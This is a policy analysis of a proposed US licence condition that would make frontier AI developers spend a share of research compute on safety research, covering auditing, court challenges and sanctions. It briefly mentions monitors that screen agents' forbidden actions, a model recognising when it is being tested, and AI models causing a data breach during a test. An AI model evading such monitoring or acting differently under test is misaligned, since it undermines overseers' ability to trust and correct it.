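Anthropic's 6% is the best recent figure for a leading developer. It covers 13–20 July 2026, and the company calls it conservative because of how it classified work that served both purposes. Press reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. Soni describes it as the safety share of research carried out by AI, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work.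 Soni's account is the better guide because it came from Reuters on the day of publication, but the 12% is too uncertain to use in setting a rate.

One week is also a small sample, and the share might have been quite different if a large training run had started or finished that week. The company labelled its own work and published the number while arguing publicly for slower AI development, so it had some interest in appearing careful. But 6% is unflattering, so deliberate inflation is less likely.

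No comparable current figure appears to exist for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The 1–2% reported for OpenAI's former Superalignment team excludes the company's other safety work. A regulator would therefore have to collect at least a year of records, using a common definition of safety research, before it could say how much a given rate would add.

A 10% rate would require Anthropic to do more than it does now. Gan assumes in his model that the speed of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it receives, which allows a rough estimate of the slowdown. If a company raised its safety share of research compute from 6% to 10% and took it all from capability research, capability research would fall from 94% to 90% of the total and run at √(90/94), or about 98%, of its previous speed. At a 25% safety share, it would run at about 89%. An 11% slowdown is large for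 a company racing its competitors, though it would matter less if the same condition bound all of them.

A sudden increase could also require more safety researchers than are available. If research compute tripled in a year while the rate doubled from 5% to 10%, safety compute would grow sixfold. Starting at 5% and publishing the later increases in advance would be better.

The steps could depend on capability instead of dates. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, suggests a 25% share once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 169. This approach would spare companies a higher rate if progress stalled. The 25% figure is weakly supported, though, because it comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety, most of which pays for equipment and procedures, not research.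 A private organisation's index is also a poor basis for a legal duty, since the organisation could revise its method and so change every company's obligation.

### Averaging, records and shortfalls

Even with a one-year averaging period, a company could delay most of its safety research if its compute is growing fast. If its research compute grows steadily and triples over the year, the last quarter accounts for about 36% of the total. The company could do no safety research for nine months, then spend 28% of the final quarter's research compute on safety and still average 10%. It could postpone far less if the licence also set a floor of 7% in every quarter. A company that did only the minimum for nine months would then need about 15% in the last quarter to average 10%.

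The rule on surpluses is more generous because early safety research is worth more in Gan's model. A company that does extra work this year has already done some good by the time it claims the credit. Growth also limits the credit, since a surplus of 20 million chip-hours is a smaller percentage of next year's larger total.

Dean and Larsen describe records that could support such a clause. For each research workload, the company logs who ran it, on which chips and when, with links to the code and data. If an agent started the job, the company also records which one. AI tools and staff then classify the workloads, and the company estimates how much capacity sat idle. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 19% to customers, while 7% is idle. Small amounts go to safeguards and to customer use that feeds into training.

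They suggest that each disclosure also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. An auditor could sample the work that earns safety credit in the same way. If a fifth of the credited compute were mislabelled capability work, the chance of a sample of 30 missing all of it would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. If only a twentieth were mislabelled, it would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. To recognise a mislabelled project in the sample, the auditor would still need access to the code and somebody who understands it.

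Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat their basic method, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error at the invented developer could reach $600 million, more than its safety share of $500 million. They designed the system to verify a much bigger change, a fall in capability research from 66% of compute to 20%.

An auditor of a safety share can narrow the problem by concentrating on the work that earns credit. Hiding $100 million of capability research from the base reduces a company's 10% duty by $10 million, whereas relabelling that research as safety work lets the company avoid $100 million of real safety research. Hidden compute still matters, so the clause covers chips that somebody else owns, because a company might run experiments through a contractor.

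METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already reviewed one laboratory from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. A licence could let a company redact its methods from a published audit, but not its compute totals, its safety share or the auditor's estimate of error.

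Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures such as its division of compute, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This could test the records before Congress made them compulsory. But a company can stop inviting evaluators, so an auditor under a licence should answer to the regulator.

Falling short should cost a developer more than complying. At $2 a chip-hour, the invented developer's $6 billion buys 3 billion hours, of which 500 million are exempt, so it owes 250 million hours of safety research. If it does only 220 million, it saves $60 million, but the clause requires it to give outsiders 45 million hours, worth $90 million. Because it missed more than a tenth of what it owed, it also can't start its next large training run until it has handed over those hours. The company knows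 these penalties in advance, as a nuclear operator knows when it must shut down a reactor with a broken generator. The regulator doesn't have to choose between issuing a warning and closing the business.

### A licence for the company or for each model?

Licensing each model separately gives the government frequent opportunities to check a developer. The White House did something close to this in June 2026, when it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Transformer called this a de facto licensing regime and complained that it had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release.

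A two-week delay may be enough to test a model, but it leaves little time for new safety research. Licensing each model separately also encourages calculating the research share from the final training run alone, because that is the only compute that clearly belongs to one model. This is the wrong base, since the invented developer's $5 billion of experiments helps several models, including some it may never finish. If each model had its own research duty, the company could argue that most experiments belonged to a different one.

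The share therefore belongs in the company's licence, as a standing condition. Permission for each model can still help enforce it. When the company applies to train or release a model, the regulator can check that its last quarterly report is complete and that it has made up any shortfall in safety research. This check takes a day, and the regulator doesn't have to decide again how much research is enough.

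The regulator should grant the first licence only after an auditor confirms that the logs capture all the company's compute, since every later calculation depends on those logs. At renewal, the regulator should revise the rate using the industry's results from the previous term.

### How long should the licence last?

David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said in October 2026 that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in September. Not every release is a large advance, but Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. A five-year licence issued at the start of that year would still be in force, on terms set before this acceleration.

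Compute may change even faster than capability. If a company's compute tripled every year, it would use 81 times as much in the fifth year of a licence as in the first. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for so long, but a regulator shouldn't have to predict when it will slow.

Developers would prefer a long licence term because they buy compute years ahead. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until April 2036, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic must pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If a company were refused renewal after two years, it could be left paying for chips it may no longer use for training, though it could still use them to serve customers. This is a good reason to promise renewal to companies that have met their conditions and to limit how far the rate can move, but not to fix the rate for a decade.

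A one-year term would suit the technology better but might be unworkable. Reviews and appeals under S. 5616 could take 280 days, so if renewals followed a similar process, a disputed licence could be under review for about three quarters of its term. A two-year term is a compromise, and works only if the regulator can begin the renewal review about a year before the licence expires.

### Alternatives to a share

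A company could pay cash into a common research fund, which is easy to verify. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a small fund of this kind, the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the project had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The invented developer's share would be more than ten times that amount. A fund that large would struggle to find enough good researchers at first, and it would have to buy chips in a market where Anthropic says its customers already want more compute than it has. Outside researchers would also need access to the company's unreleased models. A fund therefore suits part of the duty better than all of it. The clause makes up shortfalls with donated chip-hours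 because outsiders can use them at once.

Named studies, like those the US drug regulator orders, can give useful answers, but they often finish late and cover only questions that officials know to ask. So they should count towards the safety research share but not replace it.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest specifying in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would impose little burden if the danger never arrived, and they are unsure whether slowing development would do more good than harm. But the safety research would start late, when the company needed the results almost immediately. It might not start at all, since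 the company could comply by serving more customers, which would spread the benefits of existing AI.

The most direct alternative is to require a safety result and let each company decide how much research it needs. For example, the law could limit how often a company's agents attempt something forbidden. Anthropic screens every action its agents take, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A regulator could require a rate no higher than one in 100,000. But a lower rate might mean that the agents behaved better, that the screening missed more, or that the company had loosened its rules, so a company could meet the target simply by blocking less.

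### Is a share too poor a measure of safety?

Critics can fairly object that chips are only an input. Some of the best safety work, such as a mathematical argument or a careful reading of how a model failed, may need little compute and so earn no credit. The rule can also penalise efficiency, because a team that finds a way to run an experiment with a tenth of the chips must find other safety work for the rest, or the company falls short. A company would also earn no credit for choosing not to train a dangerous model, though that might reduce risk most.

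More safety research could also increase capability. If a technique for supervising agents lets a company give them longer tasks, a larger safety share could speed up the development it was meant to make safer. Gan finds that fixing a share in advance does the most harm in this case. The rule against credit for equally mixed work reduces the problem, but people can't always predict where research will lead.

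The reply is that no better measure exists yet. To rely only on results, a regulator would need a test that predicts how a future model will behave outside the test, even if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Passing today's tests is some evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that a company has prepared for its next model. A safety research share at least pays for people and chips to work on that problem, including on better tests.

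That argument justifies a modest share alongside safety tests, but it weakens as the share rises. At 10%, wasting some chip-hours is acceptable for the sake of research that might not otherwise happen. At 25%, companies would have stronger reasons to relabel work and fewer good projects to fund, so the regulator should have evidence that the first 10% produced useful research before raising the share. If evaluators eventually develop tests that predict behaviour reliably, Congress could let a company meet part of its share by passing them.

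## Would the condition survive in US courts?

US courts would probably uphold a licence condition requiring a share of safety research if Congress wrote it into a statute. If an agency imposed the same condition under a general power, a company would have a good chance of defeating it in court. No court has ruled on either version because no federal AI licence exists, so this forecast relies on cases about other permits, levies and kinds of software.

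Two imagined statutes show the difference. Both require a company to hold a licence before it trains a frontier model.

- The Ten Per Cent Act writes the main terms of the example licence condition into its text: the 10% share, the $1 billion exemption, the 5% to 25% range for later rates and the donation of chip-hours after a shortfall. It also defines safety research.
- The Public Interest Act lets the regulator attach "such conditions as the public interest requires" and does not mention research. The regulator then adopts the same 10% share, with the same penalty, as a rule.

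The invented developer with $6 billion of research compute a year would owe $500 million of safety research under either Act.

### Did Congress give the regulator this power?

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. A scheme to track and license frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The Biden administration based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president put defence orders first and collect information from industry. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work for two AI safety organisations, argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that Congress meant the Act to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market. President Trump's voluntary framework has no licensing statute behind it either, although the Center for American Progress'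 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) considers it voluntary in name only. If officials added a required share of safety research to that framework, they would have no statute to cite in defending the requirement.

The Public Interest Act would at least give the regulator a statute to rely on, but a company could still invoke the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for any power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that its authority to set power plant standards using the "best system of emission reduction" let it shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court did not accept that Congress had left so large a decision to such a vague phrase.

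Mark and Scher are certain that AI licensing would raise a major question, and note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They are probably right about a licence that an agency creates on its own. But the Public Interest Act explicitly creates the licence, so the dispute would be only about the research share. If five companies each owed $500 million a year, the annual total would be $2.5 billion, far less than the $430 billion of student debt at stake in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). However, the compliance costs in the EPA case were also only in the billions.

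The company's stronger argument would be that the law doesn't give the regulator this kind of power. A power to put conditions on a dangerous product normally covers tests and security, whereas a required research share would control how a company divides its budget. The EPA lost in court after it took a similar step, going from making each power plant cleaner to choosing the country's mix of plants.

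The major questions doctrine looks less secure since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports, and six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine "appears more tenuous".

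That count may understate support for the doctrine. The three dissenters had applied it in earlier cases, and Justice Kavanaugh's dissent proposed an exception for foreign affairs. A domestic research quota would not obviously fit his exception, although the regulator could try to present AI licensing as a matter of national security. The company might not need the doctrine, since the tariffs also failed on an ordinary reading of the statute.

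*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) further weakens the regulator's position. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's reasoning if it is thorough and consistent. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still deliberately give an agency discretion, as the phrase "public interest" plainly does, but judges decide where that discretion ends. In the broadcasting case about employment forms, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, would not let the FCC rely on the public interest alone.

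### Did Congress give away too much?

A company could also challenge the Public Interest Act by arguing that Congress handed its lawmaking power to an agency. When Congress gives an agency discretion, the Constitution requires it to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This nondelegation doctrine is weak in practice. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down a statute only twice, both in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). In 1943 the Court upheld the "public interest" standard in broadcasting.

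The comment discusses *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a requirement similar to a research share. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress set no maximum rate and required only that contributions be "sufficient". Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, which produced a rate of 25.2% at the start of 2022. The challengers wanted a numerical limit in the statute. Six justices held that the word "sufficient" set an adequate limit, because the FCC may collect neither less nor more than the programme needs, and the statute describes whom the programme must help and with which services.

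The Ten Per Cent Act would pass this test easily, and its 25% maximum is the kind of numerical limit that the three dissenters wanted. The Public Interest Act is more open to challenge because nobody can calculate how much safety research is enough, whereas officials can work out what a telephone subsidy costs. The U.S. Supreme Court also repeated that an agency needs more guidance when its decisions affect the whole economy. Given the record since 1935, a court would probably uphold the Public Interest Act. But it might do so by interpreting the regulator's power narrowly, and the power to require a research share would be an obvious one to exclude.

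The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, from a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, describes a "catch-22" for Congress. If a statute names the risks known today, the major questions doctrine may stop the agency from acting on new ones. If the statute is broad enough to cover unknown risks, it may give the agency too much power under the nondelegation doctrine. Writing the research share into the statute largely avoids this problem, because Congress fixes the amount of work and researchers can turn to new risks as they appear. Congress still has to define who owes the share. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if an agency defined "frontier AI" itself, companies could challenge the definition under both doctrines.

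*Consumers' Research* also bears on the auditors who would check a company's records. A private corporation, owned by an association of carriers, prepares the figures behind the telephone charge. The Court accepted this because the FCC appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget and can change its figures before they take effect. An AI regulator could let outside auditors recommend which projects count as safety research, if it kept the final decision. It would be riskier to raise the required share automatically when a private index of AI capabilities reached a set score, because no official would have reviewed that score.

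Unlike an agency, Congress may also choose 10% as a political compromise. Courts set aside an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary and capricious", so the regulator under the Public Interest Act would have to justify 10% with evidence. It would have little to cite, since Bengio and his colleagues gave no calculation for their one third, and Anthropic's 6% describes a single week.

Making the rule would also take time. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a first White House review, 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for a final review, for a total of up to 240 days, excluding drafting. A complex rule can need 180 days of comment, which would bring the total to 360. Under the Ten Per Cent Act, the first rate needs no rulemaking, and the regulator would have to justify only later changes to it.

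### Would the share take private property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Officials could avoid paying by refusing a permit until the owner gave them what they wanted, so the Supreme Court limits such demands, called exactions. It set these limits in four cases.

*Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) concerned a couple who wanted to replace their beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission said the house would block the public's view of the sea from the road. It would issue a permit only if the couple let the public walk along their beach. The Court struck down the condition because a path along the beach would not protect the view from the road. A condition must have an "essential nexus" with the permit, meaning it must serve the same purpose that would justify refusing the permit.

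*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing supply shop in Oregon, and the city demanded about a tenth of her land for flood control and a cycle path. This time there was a connection, since a bigger shop would cause more runoff and traffic. But the city had found that the path could reduce traffic without finding that it was likely to offset the traffic from the shop. The Court held that a demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects. The city need not calculate this precisely, but it must assess the individual case.

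In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency told a landowner that he could build on 3.7 acres if he paid for work on public wetlands miles away. He refused, and the agency denied the permit. The Court held that the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests apply to demands for money as well as land, even when the owner refuses. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), George Sheetz had to pay $23,420 for road improvements, under a general fee schedule set by legislation, before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The Court held unanimously that demands set by legislation are not exempt from the tests. It left open whether a legislature must tailor the demand to each property or may set one for a whole class of properties.

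After *Sheetz*, the government could not defend the Ten Per Cent Act just by pointing out that Congress chose the number. But all four cases concern land, and it is unsettled whether the tests apply beyond land use. In 1999 the Court said that it had not extended rough proportionality beyond land-use permits. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it remarked that when a licence or registration requires safety inspections, the condition will generally satisfy both tests. The Court was assuming that the tests can apply to many kinds of licence, but it has not used them to strike down a condition on an industrial licence.

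To bring an exactions claim under *Koontz*, a company would also have to show that the government would owe it money if it imposed the same duty outright. A company required to do a share of research in-house probably could not show this. It keeps its chips, the results and any profit, so the requirement regulates how it uses its property and takes nothing away. Courts usually judge such rules by a looser test, which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The $500 million share is 5% of the invented developer's total compute budget, and owners have lost such cases after their property lost far more than 5% of its value.

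A requirement to give chip-hours to outsiders is easier to challenge. In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Running an outside laboratory's program on a company's chips looks rather similar. The Ten Per Cent Act requires the chip-hours only from a company that has missed its share, so the government could defend the requirement as a penalty. Letting the company pay a fine instead would be safer, because under *Koontz* a condition can stand if it offers at least one lawful option.

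### Is an AI model more like a pesticide or a raisin?

The government can also argue that a company accepts the condition in exchange for a valuable licence. The Court accepted such an exchange in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the EPA its safety data, which the agency could later disclose or use when it reviewed a competitor's product. The Court recognised the data as property, but found no taking where the company knew the terms when it submitted the data and the terms were rationally related to a legitimate public purpose. Monsanto could still have a takings claim over data it had submitted earlier, when the law guaranteed secrecy.

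*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits this argument. A federal programme to keep prices up required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The government argued that growers accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling produce is an ordinary use of property, so the government cannot treat permission to do it as a special benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that the product in that case was a dangerous pesticide, while raisins are a healthy food.

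Pesticides are a better comparison for frontier AI than fruit, though no court has made that comparison yet. AI companies would say that running calculations on their own computers is as ordinary as selling fruit. That is true of most computing, but a licence limited to frontier models covers a much narrower activity, and OpenAI's models have already caused a data breach during a test. The pesticide comparison becomes stronger as evidence of danger accumulates. *Monsanto* is also a reason for Congress to apply any duty to publish safety research only to work done after the law takes effect.

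If a court did apply *Nollan* and *Dolan*, both Acts should pass the first test. The government licenses frontier models because they may be dangerous, and safety research is meant to make them less so. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), RAND policy analyst Gregory Smith would make licences depend on rigorous evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which he says need "significant research and investment" to develop. Research into such evaluations serves the licence's purpose. The connection would be weaker if companies could count work towards the share on problems that would never justify refusing a licence.

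Proportionality would be much harder to prove, because nobody can show that $500 million matches the risk one company creates. The required amount grows with the company's research, which helps. The Public Interest Act has a small advantage here, because its regulator could assess each company and lower the rate for one that posed less danger. The Ten Per Cent Act could gain the same protection by allowing waivers.

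### What if companies paid cash into a common fund?

A licence could instead require each company to pay for safety research by others. The first legal issue is whether the payment is a fee or a tax. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the FCC had charged cable operators 30 cents a year per subscriber. The Court explained that a fee pays for a benefit that only the payer receives, whereas a tax benefits the public. The FCC could charge operators for the value of its services to them, but not for protecting everyone else.

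The $337 an hour that nuclear companies pay to have their applications reviewed is a fee in this sense, but a $500 million payment for research that protects everyone is a tax, whatever its name in the statute. Congress can impose taxes, and *Consumers' Research* confirms that the nondelegation test is the same for taxes and fees. However, the distinction matters a great deal to whether an agency has the power to impose the charge at all.

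In *Learning Resources*, all six justices in the majority agreed that a power to "regulate" does not include a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate share trading but cannot tax it. The regulator under the Public Interest Act might cite a 1976 decision that let the president charge licence fees on imported oil. But the statute in that case let him take whatever action he thought necessary to adjust imports, and it mentioned duties in the preceding subsection. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the 1976 decision. An order to pay into a research fund would therefore very likely fail under the Act. An in-house share might survive, because it raises no revenue for the government.

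The Ten Per Cent Act could expressly authorise the payment. Its sponsors would be wise to introduce it in the House of Representatives, where the Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to begin.

The second issue is whether the fund would force companies to pay for speech they oppose. Researchers paid by the fund might publish papers arguing that the companies should stop training larger models. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom producer objected to a compulsory levy that paid mostly for generic mushroom advertising. It wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better. The Court struck down the levy, largely because advertising was the programme's main purpose and not part of a wider regulation of the mushroom trade.

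Four years later, in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court upheld a cattle levy of $1 per head, which funded beef advertisements. The Secretary of Agriculture controlled the message, so the advertisements were the government's own speech. Citizens have no general right to withhold money from government speech they dislike.

A safety fund fits neither case well. Unlike the mushroom levy, it would exist to fund research and would be part of a wider licensing scheme. But the defence in *Johanns* depends on government control, and the government would have little control over a fund that let independent researchers reach their own conclusions. The safest design would pay for experiments and tools, and forbid grantees to spend the money on lobbying or publicity. A company that does the research itself avoids most of this dispute, because it chooses the projects and writes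 the papers.

### Is training or releasing a model protected speech?

The First Amendment challenge would mainly target the licence. Companies would argue that engineers write training code in languages other engineers read, that developers choose how a model should answer, and that the public has a right to receive what the model writes. On this view, a licence to release a model resembles a licence to print a newspaper. A requirement to get government permission before speaking is called a prior restraint, and courts treat it with great suspicion.

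The best-known precedent on software is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it abroad or online. In 1996 a federal district court held that his source code, the form programmers write and read, was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 and found the licensing rules to be an unlawful prior restraint.

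*Bernstein* is well known but has limited value as precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, the government then relaxed its rules, and the litigation ended without a final appellate ruling. The panel had also relied on cryptographers' use of source code to exchange ideas. It expressly left open whether object code, the version that a machine runs, is protected, although Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying that protection.

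They reasonably argue that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are closer to object code, because engineers discuss training algorithms with each other but don't read weights to learn each other's ideas. They expect courts to protect the algorithms but probably not the weights, and to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech. Critics can reply that a language model's function is to produce expression, so the model can't be separated from what it expresses. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared in May 2025, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or model output is protected.

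Even if software counts as speech, the government may regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's function. Courts uphold such content-neutral rules if they serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Requiring a test of whether a model can break into computers would probably meet that standard.

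A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to defend, because it depends on the content of the answer. The government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think it could succeed by relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, without demanding proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher accept that some judges may find loss of control over AI too speculative.

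The First Amendment risk also depends on which stage of a model's development the licence covers. Smith describes separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. Publishing weights for anyone to download looks most like speech, a training run has no audience yet, and a data centre is plainly equipment. Congress could reduce the risk by making the research share a condition of operating a large computing cluster, though it would then need a rule for developers who rent their chips.

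### What would a speech licence need?

If a court did treat the licence as a restraint on speech, the procedure would become important. Mark and Scher list four safeguards from earlier cases:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A content-neutral scheme needs less than this, but it still needs standards that limit the official's discretion. The Public Interest Act is weak on the first safeguard under either approach, because a hostile official could refuse almost any licence in the "public interest". That standard survived in broadcasting partly because spectrum was scarce, and AI companies do not use it. The Ten Per Cent Act sets a clear standard for the research share, but Congress would need to write equally clear safety tests for the rest of the licence.

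The last safeguard conflicts with a main reason for licensing, which is to make developers prove that their models are safe. If courts put the burden of proof back on the government, the licence would work much more like blocking power. A procedure that could take 280 days, as under S. 5616, might also fail the promptness requirement.

The research share has a better defence, since it regulates how a company uses its chips and leaves the company free to publish what it likes. Companies could still challenge it by citing *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The first $100,000 used each year was exempt, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974. A duty on the compute behind language models, with the first $1 billion exempt, would also fall on a handful of companies. The government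 would answer that Minnesota had no good reason to single out large newspapers, whereas the largest AI developers pose the risk that the research share addresses. Congress should state that reason in the statute.

A company could also object that a requirement to publish its research is unlawful compelled speech. Courts have allowed the government to require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information, which should cover quarterly compute totals. Full papers and code go beyond that kind of disclosure, so a company would have a stronger case against having to publish them.

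### Which statute carries less risk?

The ratings below are judgements about how courts might apply these cases to AI.

| Legal question | Ten Per Cent Act | Public Interest Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power to require in-house research | Low risk | High risk |
| Excessive delegation by Congress | Low | Low to moderate |
| Property, for in-house research | Low | Low |
| Property, for chip-hours given to outsiders | Moderate | Moderate |
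| Power to demand cash for a fund | Low, if the text authorises payment | Very high |
| Compelled subsidy through a fund | Moderate | Moderate |
| Speech, for the licence | Moderate | Moderate to high |

The Ten Per Cent Act is clearly more likely to survive in court, and most of its advantage comes from the few sentences that set out the research share, its range and its definition. Congress could add these to the Public Interest Act and keep that Act's broad powers for unforeseen risks. The regulator would then need to rely on the vague wording only when imposing new duties.

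The licence would face a First Amendment risk even if it were worded more precisely. If a court struck it down as a prior restraint, a research requirement that existed only as a licence condition would end too. Congress could prevent this by specifying that the 10% duty would then continue as an ordinary statutory obligation, enforced by fines. Enforcement would be weaker, but companies would still have to do the research.

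## Would a regulator withdraw a licence over a missed share, and could it abuse the power?

Even if the courts upheld the condition, a regulator would be unlikely to withdraw a large developer's licence just because the developer had missed its safety research share. Smaller penalties would be easier to impose and therefore more likely to change what companies do. Officials can also use a licence to press a company over matters unrelated to the licence's conditions. In November 2026 a federal judge found that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had probably done this to ABC.

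### Why a company might not fear losing its licence

Suppose the hypothetical developer with $6 billion of research compute has hundreds of millions of users. If its licence covered deployment and the regulator revoked it, those users would all lose the service, including firms that had built their own products on it. The shortfall in safety research would not yet have hurt anybody, so the regulator would find it hard to defend the decision to Congress.

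The developer's managers can work this out as well. The licence requires 10% for safety research, which is 250 million chip-hours a year. If the developer delivers only 6%, or 150 million, it saves $200 million at $2 an hour. If losing the licence would cost $50 billion and the managers put the chance of that at one in 1,000, the expected loss is only $50 million, so missing the share still looks profitable.

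Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom use it, and that companies know this. They recommended a range of sanctions that starts with persuasion and ends with loss of the licence.

In June 2026 a US government order caused Anthropic to withdraw two models that were available to hundreds of millions of people. But officials cited national security, the company's other models stayed available, and the government lifted the order 18 days later. The government would have trouble justifying even that much disruption over a missed research quota.

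### A ladder of sanctions

The example licence condition contains two sanctions, make-up research and a bar on large training runs. The table adds four more, in order of severity, and applies all six to the developer that delivers 6%. The added figures and deadlines are illustrative.

| Sanction | What triggers it | What it means for the developer at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | A quarter below 7% | It has 30 days to explain how it will reach 10% for the year |
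| Make-up research | A year below 10% | It owes outside researchers 150 million chip-hours, worth $300 million, within six months |
| Daily fine | Make-up hours still missing after six months | It pays 1% of their value each day, or $3 million if it has delivered none |
| Bar on the next large training run | A year's shortfall of more than a tenth of what the company owed | The bar applies at once, because it missed 40%, and ends when it hands over the hours |
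| Suspension | False records, refusing the auditor access, or training despite the bar | It must stop all training above the compute threshold, but may keep selling existing models |
| Non-renewal | Serious shortfalls that it has not made up by the end of the two-year term | It may not train new large models, and has a fixed period to move customers elsewhere |

If the developer devotes only 6% of its computing to safety research from January, its first quarterly report will show the shortfall in April, leaving most of the year to correct it. If it does nothing, it will end the year 100 million computing hours short and owe 150 million. It will have saved $200 million but must provide computing worth $300 million, so it will be $100 million worse off than if it had complied.

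The bar would probably matter more to the company than that $100 million, because competitors could train their next models while it waited. But its research chips provide about 8.2 million hours a day, so the company could cover the debt and end the bar in about five weeks by using half of them. Outside researchers may not be able to use so much computing that fast. The regulator could let the company deposit the hours with a cloud provider for researchers to use later, and end the bar once the company has done so.

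A developer that reached 9.5% would face a much smaller penalty and could keep training. It would fall 12.5 million hours short, or 5% of what it owed, and would hand over 18.75 million hours, worth $37.5 million.

The daily fine has to be large enough to make the company deliver the hours. A flat $1 million a day, the maximum in S. 5616, would take 300 days to match the $300 million cost of the make-up research. A daily fine of 1% of the value of the outstanding research would take 100 days. The company would still owe the hours after paying the fine.

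Suspending a licence is a more credible threat than revoking it because customers keep the models they already use. If one of those models were dangerous, the regulator would need to act under the licence's safety rules, however much the company had spent on research.

### Notice, and a chance to comply

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets general rules for how federal agencies make decisions. Under section 558(c), before an agency begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the action and a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the breach was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

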